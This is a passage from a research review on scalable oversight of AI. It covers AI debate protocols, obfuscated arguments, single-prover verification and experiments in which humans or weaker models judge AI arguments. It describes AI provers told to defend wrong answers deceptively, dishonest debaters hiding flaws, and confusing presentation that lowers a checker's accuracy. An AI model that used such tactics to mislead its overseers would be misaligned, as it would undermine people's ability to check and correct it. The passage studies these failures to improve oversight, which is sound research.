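More time would not solve the problem. With c = 0.9, the guaranteed chance that a good schedule survives 332 checks is less than one in a trillion. To keep false rejections below 20%, she could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 checks. Going through the whole list once is much more practical, because it takes 100 checks and the limit becomes about one mistake in 450. That is still hard for a person comparing times by eye, but easy for a computer program. The best way to use limited effort on such a claim may be to have a program compare the times while she makes sure that the list is complete.

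### Simulations with AI models in both roles

Sedoc and colleagues tested a looser version of the dialogue with two AI models. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five separate statements. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest statement, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the prover had not changed it.

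The study used questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader set. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the records, separating cases where the prover's first answer was right from those where it was wrong.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
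| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

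On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. With Sonnet and Haiku, 94% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 51% of the others. But these rates are not very stable. *Trust but Verify* also reports another set of runs for the same pair, in which Haiku accepted 77% of the answers instead of 55%, and only 84% of those were right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Of the answers it accepted, 15% were right, compared with 22% of the others. The 95% interval for this difference just includes zero, so the safest conclusion is that Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only one possible explanation, because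 the records are not enough to establish why Haiku accepted an answer.

Sedoc and colleagues also suggest that such a reversal can warn users, even without an answer key, that the questions are too hard for a verifier. But finding the reversal requires knowing which answers were right. A user with a new question would see only that Haiku had accepted the answer.

In a harsher test, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

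Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's sincere mistakes, a higher rate than for these deliberate ones. The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Sonnet made its sincere mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and probably for Haiku too, whereas the deliberately wrong answers covered every question, including the easy ones. A low acceptance rate for deliberate mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how many sincere ones get through.

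None of these rates is an estimate of q or δ. The AI verifier had no list of prescribed checks and kept no score, and it could accept an answer without asking any questions. The two sets of instructions to deceive also fall far short of covering every strategy a prover might use.

### Where the numbers would have to come from

For some tasks, such as the matrix test and the list of requirements, q follows from the structure of the problem. But a and c have to come from observation, and c is especially hard to establish because it must hold for every answer the prover could give.

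Average accuracy cannot provide such a limit. Suppose an organiser compares session times correctly 99% of the time when the system presents them clearly and 59% of the time when it puts them in a confusing table. If nine answers in ten are clear, her average is 95%. With q = 0.20, two checks at 95% would let a false claim through at most 6% of the time. A prover that always used the confusing table could raise this to 28% without making a single false statement. A developer who measured her accuracy on ordinary answers would not discover this. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people made more mistakes after training had changed how a model presented its answers.

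*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much presentation matters. It reports results from 125 undergraduates who each judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. Students who saw plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 66% of the time. Those who saw the steps as a diagram, with the problem beside it and each variable in its own colour, judged 85.6% correctly and located the faulty step 85% of the time, and they were no slower. This fits the idea that a lower load raises c, but the researchers changed several features at once, so the diagram itself may not explain the improvement.

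The percentages can't be used as values in the model. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so the accuracy figures mostly reflect how often students noticed an error and are little guide to how often they reject sound work. The students also judged whole solutions, and nobody was trying to confuse them. The statistics may also be unreliable, because Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for accuracy, fault location and time, which looks like a copying error.

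Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can reliably perform the checks in their model, and propose an experiment. People with similar expertise would review the same claims with the same tools and total time. One group would check each whole claim once, a second would make local checks using a fixed, indexed file of evidence, and a third would make the same local checks but ask for the evidence as they went. Comparing the first two groups would measure the benefit of splitting the review, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of asking questions. Time spent choosing questions and finding evidence would count against people's budget. The model already counts that work as effort, but none of its worked examples estimates how much effort it takes.

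## Letting an opponent choose the step to check

If the conference organiser misreads up to one comparison in ten, she needs 332 random checks to have less than a 5% chance of accepting a schedule that contains a single conflict. If someone pointed out the conflict, she could reduce that chance to 1% by checking it twice, provided that her mistakes were independent. Debate relies on this difference. One AI system makes an argument, a second is rewarded for exposing mistakes in it, and the judge checks only the step that the second system disputes.

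*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debate might go when one AI system has written a large change to a program. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the change defends it by tracing the function line by line. The opponent then disputes one line of the trace, where the program calls a library (code that other programmers wrote). The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the version of the library in use differs from the documentation. The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

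The opponent has to know the subject as well as the author does. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post on the theory of debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. The legislators who passed these laws did not realise that a few phrases in them gave Moses enormous power. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed to those phrases.

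### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

Cross-examination is a simple form of debate in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. Suppose Alice claims a circuit's output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1.

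1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or accepts what she has written.
3. The judge looks at the gate Bob named and its two inputs. If the value is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins, unless the output she wrote down was 1.

For example, take a circuit with three gates. The first computes 1 AND 1, the second computes 0 AND 1, and the third combines their results with OR, so the true output is 1. Alice claims it is 0. If she writes 1, 0 and 0 for the three gates, Bob names the third. If she writes 0 for all three, the third gate follows from the other two, but the first is wrong, so Bob names the first. At least one gate must be wrong, because if every gate followed from its inputs, the output would be right. The list of gates therefore has coverage. If Alice's claim is true and she writes down the correct values,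 Bob has no wrong gate to name.

Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge then reads three more, for the gate and its two inputs:

bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a million gates this is about 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds only one more. If a single gate were wrong, a judge who checked gates at random would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of finding it.

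The 2026 paper defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate about it correctly. It proves that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that debates of manageable length can decide. These are roughly the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The number can't be much lower, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

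According to the paper, checking a debate about an input of a million bits takes around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum. The upper limit also depends on the size of the circuit needed to check the debate. If that circuit had a million cubed gates, the limit would be 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though. Twenty of the 23 bits only identify the gate to check, and the judge then answers one question about it. Judging one step of a prose argument can take much longer.

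The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong gate. The paper leaves open how many bits a judge would need with more limited debaters, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if it has a flaw that neither debater can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody had found. The debate is about whether the number has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater uses a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

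- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X;
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably answer such questions could find the factors. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that some step in the proof must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. If the judge asks for more detail, every claim she examines in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every claim in the dishonest one. For instance, if the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, at most two of the ranges contain an actual factor.

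Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would make a debate fail. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so not finding one is evidence that the proof is sound. They worry more about cases where the honest debater cannot give such an explanation.

Their experiments with human debaters and judges used physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could produce an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. Each argument had only a few flawed steps but was too long for anyone to find them by checking a few branches. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

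A dishonest debater can give the same answer to a long argument for a true conclusion. In both cases, the judge sees one debater call a complicated argument reliable and the other say it contains a mistake somewhere. Rejecting every long argument that depends on all its steps would rule out honest ones too. So would rejecting arguments that differ from the debater's original reasoning, because an honest expert may have reached the conclusion through intuition and shortcuts, and then has to build a different argument for a judge who doesn't share them.

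Small doubts about single steps can add up to defeat an honest argument, so the judges often needed to be 99% confident about one claim. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the debaters' largest disagreement about any claim was over whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. But if a dishonest debater gives each of 30 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

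Barnes and Christiano scored debaters on how accurate their probabilities were. If they had only counted wins, a debater who gave 99.99% to a claim that deserved 98% would have won 98% of the time by exaggerating. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what turns out to be true. The honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. If the judge gives the claim a probability p, the honest debater comes out ahead only if

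p × ln(0.999/0.96) > (1 − p) × ln(0.04/0.001)

This requires p to be more than about 98.9%. A judge who is 98% sure of a true claim would favour the wrong debater, even though that level of confidence would be impressive for most steps in prose.

Barnes and Christiano recruited online workers as judges, but the workers judged poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the physics would still be hard for them.

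This evidence consists of worked examples and the researchers' experience. It includes no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples still show that the difficulty also arises outside artificial problems about large primes. They also undermine the assumption that an opponent who knows a conclusion is false can point to the false step.

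### Writing out the whole argument first

One remedy is to make the debaters write out their complete arguments in language the judge can understand. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed this idea into doubly-efficient debate, which keeps the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She tells an AI system to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results.

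Alice carries out these instructions and records every step. When the instructions call for human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, she predicts what an expert would say. Bob then points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. Even if the literature contains 3,000 studies, an expert might have to judge only one.

The honest debater needs little more than the computing power the original task requires, even if the dishonest one has far more computing power. An honest Bob can follow the instructions himself and compare his record with Alice's. Because Alice has written down every step, she can't hide an error in an unseen part of the argument.

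If experts disagree about whether a study is flawed, Alice predicts the probability that an expert will call it flawed, and the two debaters toss coins together to pick an answer with that probability. If Bob disputes the probability, the judge needs several expert opinions. To distinguish a true figure of 50% from a prediction of 60% by two standard errors, the judge would need about 100 independent judgments. This number does not grow with the length of the task, but it can be much larger than one.

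Writing everything out may take the AI systems too much work, however little the judge has to read. To defend a change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. If an AI system solves a problem in a million steps that only it can follow, and explaining each step to a person takes another million, the full record would have a trillion steps.

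A recursive debate would be much shorter. Alice would write out her million steps, Bob would choose one, and Alice would explain only that one in another million steps, for a total of two million. But Bob must know which of the first million steps to choose. If neither debater knows which step is wrong, they have an obfuscated argument again.

The post also explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. In the example with large primes, he could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she makes a false claim. For this to work, Bob must be able to create problems of the same kind with answers he knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones. The post describes cryptographic problems for which the first condition fails. A reader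 objected that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know", and the reply was that nobody yet knew how to make this protocol work.

### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the side making the argument also has to locate a mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

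In the RSA-2048 example, Bob no longer has to know which of Alice's two claims is false. He might give each a 50% chance. To defeat him, Alice has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, but she can't find the factors either. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a soundness result for this protocol. An honest Bob can, on average, defeat a dishonest Alice even if her argument is obfuscated, but he needs computing power comparable to hers. The proof constructs Bob by having Alice play repeatedly against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed. The guarantee covers average results over many questions during training and does not limit the chance that a particular argument misleads a particular reader.

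Completeness is harder to guarantee because Bob could defeat a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice can find a stable argument, which is roughly one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Alice must also be able to solve the subproblems she divides the claim into.

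An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true is unstable. If Bob lowers each step from 100% to 99%, the chance that all of them are true falls to 37% if errors in the steps are independent, and could fall as low as zero if they are not. An argument is more stable if its conclusion holds whenever more than half of its 100 subclaims are true. If each subclaim is 99% likely, one is false on average, so the chance that 50 or more are false is at most 1 in 50, however the errors are related. The conclusion is therefore still at least 98% likely.

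This example uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, as the corrected definition of stability does. An earlier version of the paper used the probability of each subclaim given other subclaims, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three co-authors found and fixed the error.

Alice needs only one stable argument. For example, she might supply many tests for a program she has written, so that Bob can doubt any one of them and still conclude that the program probably works. But if every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. They also think people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right.

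Each round follows only one subclaim, so people do not have to judge the whole argument. This saves human effort in the same way as ordinary recursive debate, and Alice does not have to write everything out.

Critics objected in 2025 that the protocol does not solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem, which was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from long honest ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. Defenders replied that many people had thought obfuscation threatened soundness, so a proof that it threatens only completeness should change their minds. The critics are right about the original examples. The protocol may reject an honest physics argument in which any of 30 claims could be fatal. But it can accept long arguments that are stable, which is an improvement on rejecting every long argument.

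How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. The critics suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But they also gave a case where such evidence seems hard to provide. A model that learned to translate after training only on separate texts in each language, with no example translations, may be able to identify a correct translation but have no short argument for it.

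The defenders proposed an experiment in which the debaters can see a textbook proof but the judge cannot. They debate whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. It isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that. Both sides wanted more experiments with people, and the designers thought most earlier ones had been too small to detect obfuscation.

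Evidence that is treated as independent also has to actually be independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Alice could support a conclusion with 100 true subclaims that all come from the same mistaken source. Most of them would survive any small change in Bob's probabilities, but they would still be poor evidence together.

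### Doing without an opponent

All these debates need a capable opponent that argues for the truth when the first system does not. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider it risky to assume such an opponent exists, and study protocols with only one prover. If a result depends on many human answers all being right, and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check every answer.

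Chen and colleagues therefore concentrate on robust procedures, whose result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers change. In one of their protocols, the prover first fixes its list of predicted human answers with a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice it can't match to a different list. It then proves that the claimed result follows from the list. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people the same questions, which takes 20 human judgments if ε is 10%. If the result is false, the chance that all 20 judgments match the list is at most about 12%.

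If ε is 1%, the same formula requires 200 judgments. The hash also protects only against a prover with limited computing power. Another version by Chen and colleagues works against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it can need more judgments when later questions depend on earlier answers. With ten levels of such questions, it needs about ten times as many, ignoring smaller factors.

They also describe a protocol in which the verifier looks up only one answer. It works when the answers are the values of a suitable polynomial, so that an error changes the values almost everywhere, as in the codes behind probabilistically checkable proofs. A database can be put into this form, but the verifier then has to look up the value at a random point, which may not correspond to any entry in the database. Nobody has shown that human judgment has a similar structure.

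*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan and colleagues) replaces the hash with a saved copy of the AI system. The prover computes a long encoded record of its answers and the calculation but does not send it. Each time the verifier reads one place in the record, it first restores the prover to the state saved just after the prover fixed the record. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, as long as it has no memory outside the saved state. The number of human judgments again depends on 1/ε.

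Guan and colleagues set the risk of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, so the checking program in their experiment looked up about 76 answers. In a typical case, the majority vote was robust to changes in about 31% of the answers, so nine checks would be enough for a 5% risk. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this task did not need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many answers directly. They also chose images whose votes were robust, so the experiment does not show how often real tasks would be robust.

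In both papers, the verifier must know the exact procedure the prover is supposed to follow, even if she lacks the time to carry it out herself. The researcher with the caffeine studies meets this condition because she wrote the instructions. Someone who receives an AI system's argument for a surprising conclusion may have no such instructions. Chen and colleagues list this case as an open problem.

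### When the people are wrong

Doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the two single-prover protocols all treat people's answers as correct, because they define the right result as whatever the procedure would give if people answered every question in it. Suppose experts habitually overlook a certain flaw in studies of caffeine. An honest Alice must predict that they will accept studies with that flaw. Bob has no grounds for objecting, because her prediction is accurate, and the debate ends with a false conclusion even though everyone followed the rules.

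Cross-examination on a circuit avoids this problem by assuming a judge who never errs. With a real judge, letting an opponent choose the step could make her errors more harmful. Suppose she would misjudge one step in 10,000. If she checked one step at random, she would almost always judge it correctly. But an argument with a million steps would contain about 100 that she would misjudge, and a dishonest Bob who could find one of them would defeat an honest Alice every time, despite the judge's high average accuracy.

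Irving, one of the inventors of debate, separates this problem from the design of the protocol. He compares debate to a shortcut through a very large computation that could, in principle, examine every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, even the full computation may give an unsafe answer, so a perfect shortcut would not help. He is particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work.

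Robust procedures offer some protection against human error. If the result stays the same when any 10% of the answers change, people can get up to 10% of them wrong without affecting it. Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with slips and individual disagreements, but much less with a mistake that most people make.

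*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for debates when nobody knows which questions people answer wrongly. Bob may replace the human answers to at most a share ε of questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up under any set of errors of that size.

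The share depends on which collection of questions it is measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A reader of the post raised the opposite problem. Only a tiny share of all possible questions bear on any one claim, so Bob might be allowed to replace every answer that matters, and Alice could then lose even when she is right.

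Someone also has to choose ε, the allowance for human error, but many of the questions that debate is meant to settle have no answer key to show how often people are wrong. The reply to this objection was that teams of experts with more time could answer some of the questions better, which would allow a rough estimate. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. But this would set ε by how much the system can still do, and people's actual errors might exceed it.

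## What happened when people judged AI arguments with help

Experiments can measure how often judges make mistakes with help from an opponent, a critic or a list of questions. Researchers use questions with known answers and choose judges who lack something the experts have, such as the source text or specialist knowledge.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one or two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions, but the debates did not make judges more accurate, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

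Michael and colleagues had more success a year later. Their 19 participants, mostly student debaters at New York University, took turns debating and judging. Each question was about a science fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software marked quotations as verbatim, so the judge could trust their wording. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single human expert argued for the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn.

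Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They did better in debates even though debaters revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% for consultants. Verifying quotes shows that they are real, but a dishonest consultant can quote accurately and leave out the sentence that would expose him. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the evidence a dishonest debater leaves out.

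Michael and colleagues added the consultancies four months after the debates began, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Debate's advantage depended on skilled debaters. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that it deceived judges 13% of the time, whereas dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time.

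In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters that could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate again helped human judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, citing both Khan's and Parrish's experiments. So some of the benefit probably comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge, and debate may not make her any better at checking an argument when she already has all the evidence.

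### Claims on which people already have opinions

Almost all of Michael and colleagues' judges began a debate close to 50–50, because they had no prior opinion about a story they hadn't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose a subject on which people already have opinions, COVID-19. They collected 121 factual claims, for example about how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half with sceptical ones.

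In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with a consultant by 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

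A single consultant often talked judges out of a correct answer. When a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge was still right at the end only 49% of the time. Across all sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges ended up wrong about 63% of the time, compared with 30% with debate.

Judges' confidence was also a better guide to the truth after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

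### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People who consult an AI system usually expect it to be right more than half the time. For this reason, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants in *Confirmation bias* that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own best guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answers would have scored 75%. People who read the arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit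 from the arguments.

In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations. In 40 of them, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that is consistently wrong.

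In the second study, which allowed far more effort, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the first item on the list was the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the answers. That is a good local check, but experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. The group with the lists averaged 73%, and the group without them averaged 74%.

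Copying GPT-4 would again have given 75%. The scores of people without the lists were also similar, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Scores would be this close together if most people followed GPT-4 on most questions. Ten people who researched the same questions without any AI answer averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but seeing the AI's answer gave the others no clear advantage.

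People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so the research helped them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in GPT-4's argument. A wrong argument can contain many true claims, so a reader who looks up five and finds no mistake may feel surer without having checked the claim that makes the argument wrong.

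Bias may be only part of the explanation. Someone without legal training could search fairly and still not find or understand the evidence against a wrong answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by having one group do its research before seeing the AI's answer.

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that these participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which raises accuracy without anyone having to judge an argument. This strategy would stop helping once models could answer every question their users could. In the factual part of the experiment, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, since people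 may have asked more about harder questions.

A reviewer can be biased in this way even if nobody shows her the AI's answer. When asked whether a capable system is safe, she can guess what it would say and may start out inclined to agree. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and want researchers to test oversight methods on judges who already have such a belief.

### Debates with no text to quote

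Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotations. They analysed responses from 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

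One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, while the other debater argued that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The number of people who changed their minds is more revealing:

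| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

A consultant was about as likely to talk people out of a right answer as out of a wrong one, while debate mostly moved people towards the right answer.

Even so, 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and the difference between their final accuracies could be due to chance. The false side may have been unusually easy to attack, because the instructions required its debater to defend a sweeping false position, such as that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed. A dishonest prover could choose a subtler error. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

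After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although accuracy did not improve. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Judgments made with high confidence after a debate were still more often right than the rest. In a pool that included people from the group discussions described below, 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. But only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a reviewer who relied on them would need another way to settle the rest.

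Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, after the fact, and took each group's majority verdict, which was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Collecting separate votes therefore seems a better use of several people's time than discussion.

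### Critiques written by AI models

A judge may need only a critic rather than a whole debate, as in Leike's codebase example. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of help. Elasky and colleagues report that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, but the critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to criticise.

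Invented problems would do less harm if people could recognise them. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of false arguments and invents one in 30% of sound arguments. A reader who always believes the critic rejects 80% of the false arguments, but also 30% of the sound ones. If she instead checks each criticism, and believes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the invented ones, she rejects 72% of the false arguments and only 6% of the sound ones. Her checking reduces soundness a little but improves completeness much more. If she gets tired and starts to believe every criticism, she goes back to rejecting 30% of the sound arguments.

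Elasky and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with weaker AI models in place of human judges. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge could see both the problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before.

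A single critique produced nearly all of this improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the two combinations without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests it would be useful to test whether people check a critic's objection or just repeat it.

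### What a model in the judge's place can show

Other researchers have replaced the human judge with a model weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge model to answer directly. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other contests between a stronger model and a weaker overseer. Debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but the overseer's success rate fell in all four contests as the overseen model became stronger. Recchia and colleagues add that more capable judges in such debates may have done well because they already knew the answers.

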